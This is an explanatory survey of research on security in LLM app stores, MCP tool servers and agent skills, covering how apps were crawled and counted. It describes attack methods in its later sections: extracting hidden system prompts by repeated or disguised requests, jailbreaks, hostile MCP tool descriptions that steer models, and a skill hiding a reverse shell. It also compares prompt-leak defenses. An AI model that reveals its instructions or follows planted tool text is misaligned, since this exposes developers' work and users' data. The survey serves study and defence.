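# Security measurement of LLM app stores, plugin platforms and MCP servers by Chinese research groups

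## LLM app stores, tool servers and the groups that measure them

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Since late 2023, OpenAI and other companies have let outside developers turn such a model into a narrower product and offer it to the public. A developer adds written instructions, and sometimes files or a link to an outside service, to make an LLM app such as a homework tutor, a trail guide or a fictional character to talk to. OpenAI calls its version a custom GPT. LLM app stores are the sites that list and host these apps, including OpenAI's GPT Store, FlowGPT, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze.

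A second market appeared after November 2024, when the AI company Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Programs that offer tools or data through MCP are called MCP servers, and users find them in catalogs called registries.

People who install an LLM app or tool server usually know nothing about who made it. Phone app stores have had the same problem for years. Since 2024, researchers at several Chinese universities have studied the newer stores in much the same way, by crawling them and counting how many items are malicious, leak data or have security flaws. The problems they can count depend on what an LLM app contains and how much of it outsiders can see.

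### What an LLM app consists of

Most of an LLM app is ordinary prose. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the developer writes instructions, also known as the system prompt, that tell the model how to behave and what to avoid, and the platform applies them to every conversation. Hou, Zhao and Wang compare this text to the app's source code in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*. Changing the text does change the app, but the comparison is less useful for predicting what the app will do, because the model interprets the text anew in each conversation and can answer the same request differently.

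The developer can also upload knowledge files, documents that the app draws on when it answers. OpenAI allows 20 per GPT, each up to 512 MB. The third part is a connection to outside services. In a custom GPT this is an Action, a link to a web service that the developer describes in a machine-readable schema. On Coze, developers can instead pick a plugin, a ready-made tool, from the platform's plugin store. Either way, some of what the user types may go to a third party. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* warns that the company does not audit or control how those services use or store the data.

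According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, a GPT's public page may include its name, icon, description, category, capabilities, sample questions, ratings and some details about the builder. Store users can chat with the GPT but cannot open its settings, so its instructions stay hidden. FlowGPT lets each developer decide whether to show an app's instructions. Researchers may therefore see how an app is advertised but not the instructions that run it.

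Publishing an LLM app took little effort. OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPTs* that anyone could build a GPT without writing code, by starting a conversation and describing what it should do. To list it, the developer also had to save it for "Everyone" and verify a name or a website, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. On Cici, another ByteDance store, a name and a description were enough to create an app. The platform supplies the model, hosting and audience, so the developer has only a few paragraphs to write. OpenAI reviewed submissions with human and automated checks, and required a privacy-policy link for every public Action. Hou and colleagues nonetheless count the low barrier to entry and weak vetting at some stores among the main causes of the security problems they measured.

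Personal ChatGPT accounts can no longer create or publish custom GPTs, and OpenAI plans to retire the format, with December 11, 2026 as the standard date for affected Enterprise workspaces. The replacement is called a plugin, but it is broader than a Coze plugin. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* describes it as a package that can contain written workflows, an MCP server or both. According to OpenAI, developers publish a plugin by uploading the package, fixing any problems the automated checks find and passing a review. The Chinese crawls of 2024 therefore recorded the GPT Store while personal accounts could still publish to it, and nobody will be able to repeat them on the same store.

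### One request through MCP

An MCP exchange involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It creates a separate client to communicate with each server. The server offers the tools and may run on the user's machine or on the internet.

The official walkthrough from Model Context Protocol (2026) uses a weather server as its example. A question about the weather in San Francisco goes through these steps:

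1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with its tools, each with a name (here `weather_current`), a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema of the inputs it accepts.
2. The host merges the lists from all its connected servers into one and makes it available to the model. At this point the tool description enters the model's input.
3. The user asks the question. The model reads it alongside the tool definitions, picks `weather_current`, and writes out a call with "San Francisco" as the location and "imperial" as the units.
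4. The host intercepts the call and routes it to the right client, which sends the server a `tools/call` request.
5. The server runs the function and returns the result. The host adds the result to the conversation and the model composes an answer from it.

Words chosen by the server's author reach the model in steps 2 and 5. In step 2, the tool's description arrives before the model has called anything, and it can stay in the input through a whole conversation in which the user never needs that tool. Hosts with many servers can load descriptions on demand instead. The Model Context Protocol page on tools defines the description as "human-readable", but the model also uses it to decide when the tool applies. The same page requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on its behavior, unless the server is trusted, but it gives no such warning about the description.

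Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host enforces this boundary. This limits the information a server receives, but not the instructions its description can contain for the model. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it leaves the interface to whoever builds the host. A paper from Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) on threats to MCP examines how a hostile server can exploit this.

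In the release of July 28, 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers removed the opening handshake and the session that tied a client's requests together, so each request now carries its own version and identity data. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes the older design, in which client and server first exchanged versions and capabilities and then kept a session open. Tool listing and tool calling work the same way in both designs, so findings about tool descriptions are more likely to still hold than findings about connections.

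An agent skill is just a folder with a file of written instructions and, often, some scripts, which a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code) loads and executes on the user's machine. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, point out that installing a skill typically gives it all the user's permissions, with little checking. Their example is a skill advertised as a calculator that contained a script to open a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's computer. They contrast skills with MCP, whose code they describe as running on separately administered servers, but that is true only of remote servers. A local MCP server, such as the one that gives Claude Desktop access to files, also runs on the user's machine. A custom GPT runs on OpenAI's computers and has no such access to the user's machine.

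### The research groups

The most prolific group is at HUST in Wuhan. Haoyu Wang is the corresponding author on its main papers, and Yanjie Zhao and Xinyi Hou share first authorship on the study of six LLM app stores mentioned earlier. The group also built GPTZoo, a dataset of custom GPTs. Baojun Liu leads another group, at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Hechuan Guo, Yue Zhang, Xiuzhen Cheng and others at Shandong University wrote the MCP measurement study and its crawler with one co-author at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

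The work on agent skills is more international, so it is hard to classify as a Chinese study. Liu and Chen are at Griffith University in Australia, and their co-authors work in Singapore, in Sydney and at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University in China.

These teams come from several fields, though they are often loosely called software-engineering groups. The HUST researchers belong to a School of Cyber Science and Engineering and to a provincial laboratory for distributed system security. Baojun Liu's group comes from network security. The Shandong researchers filed their paper under network measurement, systems security and software engineering. The methods reflect this mix, with some researchers inspecting an LLM app as a program and others probing it from outside as a service.

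### What HUST took from phone apps

Before he moved to Wuhan, Haoyu Wang worked on Android app stores at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. In *Mobile App Squatting* (2020), Hu, Wang and colleagues studied apps whose names imitate popular ones closely enough to fool a hurried user, such as "Faceboook" with a third "o". Much of the later work on LLM apps takes the same approach.

The researchers used URLCrazy, an existing tool that generates misspelled web addresses, to produce 3,283 variants of the names of ten very popular apps. They searched for each variant in Koodous, a collection of more than 50 million Android apps, and found 138 apps with exactly matching names. They then looked up each match in search engines and concluded that 49 were legitimate products and 89 were squatters. One of the legitimate products, "Wochat", is a popular app whose name is one letter away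 from WeChat.

Precision is the share of flagged items that have the property a detector flagged them for. Here it was 89 out of 138, or about 64 percent, so an unchecked count would have overstated the number of squatters by more than half. Precision doesn't account for what the detector missed. While searching, the team found by hand 827 more squatting apps whose names, such as "Facebook 2", URLCrazy had not generated. The tool had therefore found fewer than one in ten of the 916 known squatters.

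The researchers wrote their own tool, AppCrazy, based on 11 patterns they had seen squatters use. On the same ten apps, it generated 1,442 names, fewer than half as many as URLCrazy, and found 946 squatting apps. This comparison somewhat favors AppCrazy, because its patterns came from those ten apps. A larger run on 426 other Google Play apps was a better test. It generated more than 224,000 candidate names and found 10,553 squatting apps, 51 percent of which counted as malicious according to VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products.

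The method is to generate candidate names by rule, search the store for them, discard the innocent matches, and only then measure how many of the rest do harm. HUST later adapted it to LLM apps under the name LLMappCrazy. Names are an even weaker guide among tool servers, because MCP does not guarantee that a server's name is unique. Researchers can download an Android app, take it apart and run it in a laboratory, but they cannot do this with an LLM app, which stays on the platform's computers. They can see only its listing and its replies.

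### The 2024 roadmap

*LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, April 2024) set out HUST's program in three stages: collecting data, analyzing security and privacy, and analyzing the market.

They propose collecting three kinds of data in the first stage. Raw data consists of an app's instructions, knowledge files and connections to other services. Metadata is what the listing shows, and user feedback covers ratings, reviews and conversation counts. The security stage sorts risks by the kind of data that would reveal them, with cloned and malicious apps under raw data, fake apps under metadata, and ranking fraud under feedback. The market stage covers developer tools, recommendation algorithms and trends.

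The paper is useful background because it pairs nearly every risk with its counterpart in phone app stores and describes the expected differences.

| Risk | Method in phone app stores | What the authors expect to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned apps | Code signing, similarity analysis | The copied thing is a prompt, so detectors need to look for duplicated prompt patterns |
| Malicious apps | Static and dynamic analysis, malware classifiers, vetting | The app generates content as it runs, which static checks can miss |
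| Outside services | Analysis of third-party code libraries | Conversations may expose sensitive details to the service |
| Ranking fraud | Analysis of rating and review patterns | Attackers can have a model write convincing reviews in bulk |

The right-hand column is conjecture, and the authors present the paper as a vision, without a specific framework or solution. Their recommendations for store managers include a security checklist at submission, stricter review for apps that handle sensitive data, a public dashboard of rejection reasons, and rewards for people who report flaws.

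The few figures in the paper need careful reading. It measures the stores' popularity by numbers of apps, monthly users, monthly visits and downloads, which are not comparable. The table lists 3 million monthly visits for Coze, but the text gives 3 million monthly active users. The paper also states that the GPT Store hosts over 3 million apps, but OpenAI announced that figure as the number of custom GPTs that users had created, of which many, but evidently not all, were public. On April 1, 2024, the largest independent directory listed in the paper held 801,185 GPTs, and the smallest held 103,739.

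### Static and dynamic analysis, and what a percentage refers to

Those directory sizes matter because most headline results in this field are prevalence figures, the share of a stated population that has some property, and that share depends on which population is used. Hou and colleagues identified 45,690 apps with knowledge files, all in the GPT Store. That is 6.9 percent of the 663,119 GPT Store apps in their data, but 5.8 percent of the 786,036 apps they collected from all six stores, two of which do not support such files. Even the higher figure is probably a minimum, because OpenAI's limits on interaction slowed the extraction, which was still under way.

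Researchers have two broad ways of deciding whether an item has the property. One is static analysis, which examines text or code without running it, for example by searching an app's instructions for banned words or scanning a script for commands that download and execute other code. It takes little enough computation to apply to everything in a store, but suspicious and innocent items often look alike. Liu and colleagues give the example of a script that reads environment variables, settings where programs commonly keep passwords and keys. The script may be loading its ordinary configuration or stealing those credentials.

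Dynamic analysis means running the item and watching what it does. For a chatbot, this means having a conversation with it. For agent skills, Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill for at most 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake credentials, and recorded whether it tried to send the credentials anywhere. Dynamic analysis settles many cases that can't be decided from the text alone, but it takes time and catches only behavior that the test triggers.

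On agent skills, Liu and colleagues report a precision of at most 1.1 percent for the best purely static method they compared, and 99.6 percent after they checked behavior. But they ran only the 4,287 skills that an initial static scan had marked as suspicious. They labeled the other 94,093 likely benign without running them because they matched no pattern, so a malicious skill that the scan missed would not have lowered the 99.6 percent.

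## Collecting the apps in a store

To measure what share of a store is harmful, researchers first need a list of its contents, which the GPT Store does not provide. Its website shows some GPTs, and visitors have to find the rest by keyword search. The exact number of public GPTs is also unknown, according to *GPTZoo* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Even a very large crawl may therefore cover an unknown share of the store.

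Researchers can collect a store's apps by opening each category page and saving every app on it, which works if the store assigns every app to a category. They can also run keyword searches, which return only the apps that match the chosen words, or follow the links in someone else's directory. They can't go through the GPT Store by counting up through IDs, because a GPT's ID is an arbitrary string (g-bo0FiWLY7 for the GPT "Consensus"). IDs are still useful for spotting duplicates and matching the same app in two sources.

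Collecting the apps is slow because platforms limit how fast a visitor can request pages, and the HUST and Tsinghua teams both kept within the limits. HUST's crawl of six stores took five months, during which Hou and colleagues saw 5,462 apps disappear, 132 of them probably for breaking store policies. The finished list therefore mixes apps from different months and includes some that were gone before the crawl ended.

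### GPTZoo

HUST started GPTZoo, its dataset of custom GPTs, from GPTs App, a third-party directory that held 840,041 GPTs on May 23, 2024 and was adding more every day. The site's operators crawled the official store, took submissions from users, and monitored search engines and social media for GPTs they had missed. HUST chose the site because it was the largest of its kind and gave more information about each GPT than OpenAI did.

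The team built the dataset as follows:

1. A crawler went through the directory's lists, 24 GPTs to a page, and saved 810,344 links.
2. It opened each link and stored 21 attributes of the GPT, including its name, author, description, category, ratings, reviews and number of conversations.
3. The team removed entries whose text fields held only special characters or nonsense, which left 763,472.
4. They removed entries with the same ID, which left 730,420.
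5. They matched the remaining entries against the official store by ID.

The last step can confirm that a listed GPT exists, but it cannot find GPTs that the directory missed. Hou and colleagues do not report how many entries failed the match. Step 3 removes GPTs with meaningless descriptions, even though people could still open them, so GPTZoo is missing some of the listings needed to study careless or deceptive descriptions.

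A separate tool then queried the GPTs to extract their hidden instructions and files. By May 24, 2024, it had succeeded with more than 16,000 GPTs, or about 2 percent of the dataset.

### Two crawls across several stores

HUST reused GPTZoo for the GPT Store part of its six-store study and collected the other five stores itself with a browser automation tool. On FlowGPT and Poe it went through every category. On Coze it scraped both the mainland Chinese and international sites, which list partly different apps. Hou and colleagues give no dates for the crawl, but their paper appeared in July 2024, so most of the work probably took place in the first half of that year.

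The second crawl, reported in *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), came from Tsinghua, with co-authors at China's National University of Defense Technology and the company TrustAI. The team also took its GPT Store data from GPTZoo, partly to avoid crawling the store again. It wrote its own crawlers for Coze, Poe and AgentBuilder, Baidu's platform for building LLM apps without code.

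| Store | HUST: apps | HUST: apps with instructions | Tsinghua: apps | Tsinghua: data until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 (3.5%) | 576,952 | April 13, 2024 |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 (2.9%) | 187,115 | September 29, 2024 |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 (72.7%) | not covered | |
| AgentBuilder | not covered | | 22,638 | September 29, 2024 |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 (36.6%) | 20,502 | September 16, 2024 |
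| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | not covered | |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 (25.8%) | not covered | |
| Total | 786,036 | 57,317 (7.3%) | 807,207 | |

The more than threefold difference between the two Coze figures, collected a few months apart, is not a reliable measure of the store's growth. HUST combined two Coze sites, while Zhang and colleagues seem to have crawled only the mainland one, since the models they list for Coze are all Chinese. The teams also used different crawlers, and neither reports what share of Coze its crawler reached.

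Stores record different things about an app, so a combined dataset needs common fields. HUST used ID, description, author, instructions, knowledge files and outside services, and kept everything else as supplementary information. Many of these fields are empty. HUST has a description for 95 percent of its GPT Store apps but only 38 percent of its Coze apps. An empty field may mean the store lacks the feature, the developer left it blank, or the crawler couldn't read it.

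Some data fields also cover only part of a store. HUST checked 182,697 of the GPT Store apps in its dataset for Actions and found them in 5,498, which is 3.0 percent of the apps it checked and 0.8 percent of all the GPT Store apps in the dataset.

### How the method of collection shapes the sample

Character.AI, a site where people talk to fictional characters, did not show its full catalog, so the HUST team searched it using 232 words from ToxicDict, its own dictionary of toxic terms. The 7,050 Character.AI apps in the dataset are the ones those searches returned. This method suited Hou and colleagues' purpose of finding apps worth investigating, but it is a poor way to estimate how common harmful apps are on the site. They classed about a quarter of the Character.AI apps whose instructions they had as malicious, and they acknowledge that the search method partly explains the high share.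 They collected Cici's apps in a similar way.

HUST could read the instructions of only 1,491 of its 51,918 Coze apps, because few developers had made them public, and it found no malicious apps among them. Those apps are not a random sample, since a developer with something to hide has good reason to keep the instructions private. Even in a random sample of that size, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2 percent, or roughly 100 of the Coze apps in the HUST data. The result is therefore weak evidence that Coze was safer than other stores, and Hou and colleagues themselves say that the shortage of instructions affected it.

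FlowGPT supplied 4 percent of HUST's apps but 44 percent of the instructions, because most of its developers published theirs. Any rate that HUST calculates over all the apps with readable instructions is therefore heavily weighted toward FlowGPT. The FlowGPT crawl may also have been far from complete. Hou and colleagues collected 34,345 apps, but they cite a press release for the claim that FlowGPT hosted hundreds of thousands.

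In the Tsinghua data, Zhang and colleagues report that 7,458 AgentBuilder apps, or 65.89 percent, had no plugin, knowledge file or workflow attached, but they don't state the base for that percentage. The two figures imply a base of about 11,319 apps, half of the 22,638 they collected. It may consist of the apps whose settings were public, since they had readable instructions for 11,176. If so, the percentage covers only apps whose developers chose to make their settings public, not the whole platform.

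### Three totals for one store

The number of apps reported for the GPT Store is 730,420 in the GPTZoo paper, 663,119 in HUST's six-store study and 576,952 in the Tsinghua study, although all three counts are based on GPTZoo.

In the six-store study, HUST names GPTZoo, with its 730,420 entries, as its source but lists 67,301 (9 percent) fewer. The team removed incomplete, irrelevant and duplicate entries from the combined data, which could account for the difference. However, it had already cleaned GPTZoo once, and it does not report how many entries the second cleaning removed.

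The Tsinghua total is 21 percent below GPTZoo's. The cut-off of April 13, 2024 would explain a lower number, because GPTZoo's figures date from late May. But Zhang and colleagues also describe GPTZoo as containing over 500,000 apps as of August 2024, which is smaller than its May total. HUST had promised to keep updating the dataset, so the two teams may have worked from different versions, but neither paper reconciles the figures.

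The choice of total matters little for most purposes. If a detector flagged 5,000 GPTs, the rate would be 0.68 percent with the largest total and 0.87 percent with the smallest. The data's shared origin is a bigger problem. GPTZoo supplied 84 percent of the apps in HUST's six-store data and 71 percent of those in Tsinghua's, so the two studies can't independently confirm each other's findings about the GPT Store. Any GPT that GPTs App failed to list is probably missing from both.

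### What the crawls found about supply

Zhang and colleagues found a surge of new GPTs around the store's official launch in January 2024, followed by a slowdown. AgentBuilder grew fastest in its first month. Coze was still growing quickly in September 2024, with no sign of slowing. The GPT Store curve covers only about three months after the launch, so it gives little evidence of the store's later history. The AgentBuilder curve includes only apps with public settings.

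**Categories.** Each store sorts its apps differently, so the Tsinghua team defined 20 categories modeled on those of the Google, Apple and Amazon app stores. It translated non-English descriptions into English and had a language model assign each app to one category. Three volunteers checked 200 of the assignments, and at least two of the three agreed with 96 percent of them. Some apps fit more than one category, such as one on Coze that simulated an ancient doctor and could have counted as education or health.

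The same three categories led on all four platforms: education and learning (16 to 21 percent of apps), data and research (8 to 13 percent), and software development (6 to 10 percent). On average, a category's share differed between platforms by less than 2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users want much the same things everywhere, but the data records what developers published, not what people used. The platforms are also less alike than the 2-point figure suggests, because the average share across 20 categories is only 5 percent. The share for data and research was more than 1.5 times as large on one platform as on another.

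**Prolific developers.** On the GPT Store, 19 developers had each published more than 1,000 apps. The most prolific had published 8,530, across all eight of the store's categories. Together the 19 account for at least 4.6 percent of the GPTs in the Tsinghua data. Their share may be higher, because HUST's version of the GPTZoo data lists an author for only 36 percent of GPT Store apps, and the Tsinghua version may have the same gap.

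Zhang and colleagues blame developers who mass-produce apps for filling the stores with low-quality apps that few people use. They did not measure the quality of these apps on the GPT Store, so the claim that they are low-quality is a reasonable guess. Some mass-produced apps did find users. Visits to apps by the ten most prolific developers on AgentBuilder and Coze ranged from 53 to 1,962,963.

Prolific developers also affect how to read a prevalence figure. A developer who publishes 8,530 apps is probably reusing a template, and a flaw in the template would appear in every copy. On the GPT Store, one such developer could change the measured rate by 1.5 percentage points. It would be useful to report the number of developers responsible as well as the number of apps.

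Most GPTs had almost no users. In GPTZoo, 414,720 GPTs, or 57 percent, showed no conversations, and another 262,473 showed 10, which is presumably a rounded figure. GPTZoo also has 5,026 GPTs in the band that starts at 1 million conversations but only 1,039 in the band below, which starts at 500,000. Higher bands normally contain fewer apps, so the directory's larger counts may be unreliable. On each of the four platforms in the Tsinghua data, the 50 most popular apps drew at least 46 percent of user activity. A harmful app among those 50 would matter much more than one that nobody opened, but the percentage of apps that are harmful counts both equally.

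### What has become of the stores

OpenAI has been retiring the GPT Store's custom GPTs in stages. In April 2026 it launched workspace agents, which carry out longer tasks for teams, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* still described custom GPTs as staying for the time being. By August 18, personal accounts could no longer create GPTs, according to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Most Enterprise workspaces lost that ability on October 26. The retirement covers all ChatGPT plans, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. Some workspaces, including those with an approved deferral, have until February 11, 2027.

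When a creator converts a GPT into a plugin, the GPT's users do not automatically get access to the plugin. According to an OpenAI notice described in enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI will not accept every plugin submitted to its public directory, but creators can also download a plugin as a ZIP file and share it directly. A future crawl of the directory would miss plugins shared only as files.

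A count of Coze apps from September 2024 is a poor guide to what the platform offers under China's new rules on human-like AI services, though the evidence is indirect. On July 15, 2026, ByteDance shut down user-made agents in Doubao, its general-purpose assistant, and Alibaba did the same in Qwen. Existing agents stopped working, and TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) gives October 15 as the date after which users could no longer recover their data. The shutdown coincided with the new rules, as Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) also notes. Coze is a separate ByteDance platform, so the shutdown does not mean that it has closed. The figures that HUST cites for FlowGPT, 4 million monthly users and $10 million in new funding, also date from 2024.

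Anyone who wants to recheck the GPT Store results will soon have to rely on saved copies. HUST shares GPTZoo's metadata with researchers but withholds the instructions, knowledge files and service data on ethical grounds, and considers requests for them case by case. Zhang and colleagues promised to release what they collected from Coze, AgentBuilder and Poe.

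## Recovering the apps' hidden instructions

HUST obtained instructions for only 7.3 percent of the apps in its six-store crawl. Developers regard the instructions as their property, and Hou and colleagues note that many won't publish them for fear that others will clone their apps. Anyone who has the text can paste it into a new app on the same platform and get something close to the original. Researchers need the instructions as evidence of what the developer told the model to do, because a listing can be vague or false.

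### Three ways to obtain the text

The easiest way to recover an app's instructions is to read them where the developer has published them. A HUST group collected 34,356 of its 57,317 sets of instructions (60 percent) this way, from FlowGPT, Poe, Coze and Character.AI.

The interface through which a store's web pages fetch data can also expose more than the pages display. Yu, Shu and colleagues at Northwestern University in the United States found in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) that OpenAI's interface returned the names and sizes of developers' uploaded files and the schemas of their outside services. They told OpenAI before publishing, and the company fixed the problem. HUST later used the GPT Store's interface to collect Action schemas. Neither team got a GPT's instructions that way.

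To recover an app's hidden instructions, researchers have to ask the app for them. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) explain why this works in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, a study from the University of Campinas in Brazil. The platform puts the developer's instructions ahead of the user's message, and the model receives everything as one stream of text. Labels mark who wrote which part, and training makes the model more likely to favor the developer, but nothing in its design enforces that preference. A user can therefore request the instructions. If the app refuses, researchers ask again, disguise the request as some other task, or draw the app into a longer conversation about how it works.

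In February 2024 a group from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the University of Southern California tried this on a large scale. (It is not the Tsinghua group, though both have a first author named Zhang.) Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, started from the 10,000 most popular GPTs, of which 7,706 were still public, and worked in three levels:

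1. A direct request recovered the instructions of 6,733 GPTs, or 87.4 percent.
2. The same request, repeated to the GPTs that had not complied, recovered 148 more.
3. A request in three languages for help in building an identical app added 39, for a total of 6,920, or 89.8 percent.

Repeating the question recovered more of the hidden instructions than rewording it did. The 39 texts from the third level are also weaker evidence, because an app that explains how to build an identical app may paraphrase its instructions instead of copying them.

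HUST used elicitation only on the GPT Store, where it recovered 22,961 sets of instructions. OpenAI's limits on interaction probably reduced that total far more than the apps' resistance to elicitation did, since the Beijing and California team succeeded with about nine in ten GPTs at around the same time.

### Checking that the text is real

A language model asked for its instructions can make up something plausible. Hou and colleagues guarded against this by checking that an app's responses were consistent and by filtering out common forms of refusal. They leave the details to their code repository. The consistency check relies on the fact that a model chooses its words partly at random, so only a copied text should stay the same from one attempt to the next.

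This check fails if a developer has told an app to answer every such request with the same false text. *A First Look at GPT Apps* reports that 17 of the 500 most popular GPTs gave an identical one-line description of themselves on March 20, 2024. A consistency check would accept that line as genuine, and a refusal filter catches only wordings that researchers already know.

Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, give the fullest account of checking extracted instructions. With co-authors at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Sun Yat-sen University and Xi'an Jiaotong University, they extracted instructions from 500 randomly chosen GPTs three times, with a different request each time. For about four in five GPTs, the three versions scored above 0.9 out of 1 on three measures of similarity. Most of the others differed because the answer also included OpenAI's standard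 text.

They then built "shadow" copies from 50 extracted texts and asked the copies and the originals the same questions. Semantic similarity, a score that compares the meaning of two answers, averaged 0.814 between copy and original and 0.825 between two answers from the same original. So the extracted text was close to the real one, and someone who had it could build an app that was hard to tell from the original.

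Their test of success is weak because they counted an extraction as valid if the answer contained the standard sentence that OpenAI puts at the start of every GPT's instructions. Yu and colleagues had already seen GPTs stop shortly after that sentence, without revealing anything the developer wrote. The same may be true of some of the extractions counted as successes.

Asking the developer is a better way to confirm that a recovered prompt is genuine than any comparison of outputs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Zhengzhou University asked developers wherever they could find a contact. Otherwise, they sent the same request ten times and required consistent content in at least seven answers. Two researchers then reviewed the logs separately, and both had to agree.

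In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) tested an extraction method on GPTs they had built themselves at Sun Yat-sen University. They extracted the instructions, tools and files and compared them with the originals. The two matched, but this shows only that the method works on GPTs without protective text.

### How often apps reveal their instructions

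The largest of these studies by number of apps is *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), by Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues from Macquarie University in Australia. It covered 14,904 custom GPTs, and Serpa and colleagues cite its finding that 92.2 percent were open to extraction. The figure of over 95 percent in its abstract is the share without adequate protection across seven threats.

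| Study | Date | Apps tested | Instructions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | November 2023 | 216 GPTs | 97.2% |
| *A First Look at GPT Apps* | February 2024 | 7,706 popular GPTs | 89.8% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | published May 2025 | 14,904 GPTs | 92.2% |
| Wei and Xue | published June 2025 | 10,000 GPTs | 98.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | about August 2025 | 96 top-ranked GPTs | 80.2% (basic request only) |
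| Yang and colleagues | published June 2026 | 1,200 apps on six platforms | 88.7% |

These figures don't form a trend, because some teams tried harder than others and they counted success differently. Yu and colleagues counted a success if one of three attempts worked, while Yang and colleagues usually required seven out of ten. Wei and Xue refined their requests by hand for the most resistant GPTs, which accounts for 217 of their successes. Wu and colleagues reached 80.2 percent with a basic request. When they tried twelve more elaborate techniques on the 19 GPTs that had withstood it, the best one worked on 16, and three well-known jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules) worked on none.

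Every row except the last describes the GPT Store, which OpenAI is closing, so those rates are now historical. The last row, from Yang and colleagues, is more relevant to the Chinese platforms. They took 200 apps from each of the GPT Store, Poe, Coze, Baidu AgentBuilder, Alibaba's Tongyi agent platform and Tencent Yuanqi. They don't say which platform had which rate, but the rates ranged from 81 to 93.5 percent. Coze instructions are therefore easy to elicit, although HUST, which read only the published ones, had them for just 2.9 percent of its Coze apps.

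*A First Look at GPT Apps* is the only one of these studies to follow the same apps over time. The team monitored two directories for about ten months and, between March and August 2024, tried to extract the instructions of each week's 500 most popular GPTs. The success rate was more than 10 percentage points lower than for the wider group tested in February. Of the 196 GPTs that stayed in the top 500 through all 21 weekly rounds, extraction worked every time for 110, never for 12, and at first but not later for 36. The researchers think developers were adding protection, which is likely, but a change in OpenAI's underlying model could have had the same effect.

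### Which instructions leak, and what protects them

To find out why some texts leak more than others, researchers need to know the true text and control the model. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, a study from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, assembled 961 prompts that were already public. They included 233 leaked GPT instructions and 332 machine-readable descriptions of outside services, and the team tested them mainly on small open models. It scored each attempt by how close the recovered text *a* came to the original *b*:

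L(a, b) = 1 − d(a, b) / min(Nₐ, N_b)

Here *d* is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn the shorter text into its best match in the longer one, and the *N*s are the lengths. A score of 1 means complete recovery. The team also counted matches at lower thresholds and short verbatim fragments.

Larger models leaked more. Longer prompts were harder to recover whole, but more short fragments of them leaked. Texts that were more predictable to a model also leaked more. Descriptions of outside services were more likely than ordinary prose to leak in full, despite containing web addresses and other strings that are hard to memorize. Liang and colleagues trace this to a few components of the model that copy words from the input to the output.

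They also tested defenses that a developer can write into the instructions. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, requests recovered the whole prompt 37 percent of the time when it was unprotected and 29 percent of the time when it asked the model not to disclose it. A decoy prompt cut the rate to 9 percent, and a repeated meaningless prefix cut it to 6 percent. Rewriting the prompt to be less predictable, which they expected to help based on their theory, raised the rate to 59 percent. They suspect that the new version was familiar to the model because the model had written it.

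Plain protective text has worked poorly on real apps. Wei and Xue found it in 2,157 of their 10,000 GPTs, and 77.5 percent of those still revealed their instructions when asked directly. Their totals imply that every GPT without such text did too, so the text does help a little. But they must have counted the GPTs whose instructions they never recovered as protected, even though they couldn't read the protective text. Longer protective passages, with examples and a set refusal, held up better. Yang and colleagues report that about 52 percent of the apps that leaked had defensive instructions. This figure alone doesn't show how well the defenses work, because nobody knows how common they are among the apps that did not leak.

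Wu and colleagues report the best result for protective text, which cut recovery from 96.3 percent to zero when they added it to rebuilt copies of leaky GPTs. However, their text lists common attacks to refuse, and they tested it against attacks they had already collected. Yu and colleagues ran a harder test, in which four experts who could adapt their attacks each made up to ten attempts on a GPT with a popular defensive prompt. All four succeeded when the GPT could run code, but only one did when it could not.

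Platforms have stronger defenses available, but these make the apps less useful. Yang and colleagues compared seven defenses on three open models, scoring leakage and usefulness from 1 to 10. The four text-based methods, all from Liang and colleagues, kept the apps useful but scored between 5.25 and 7.09 for leakage, much weaker protection than their original tests had suggested. Two methods that replace the written instructions with trained numerical vectors brought leakage below 2, but usefulness fell from around 7 to between 4 and 5.3.

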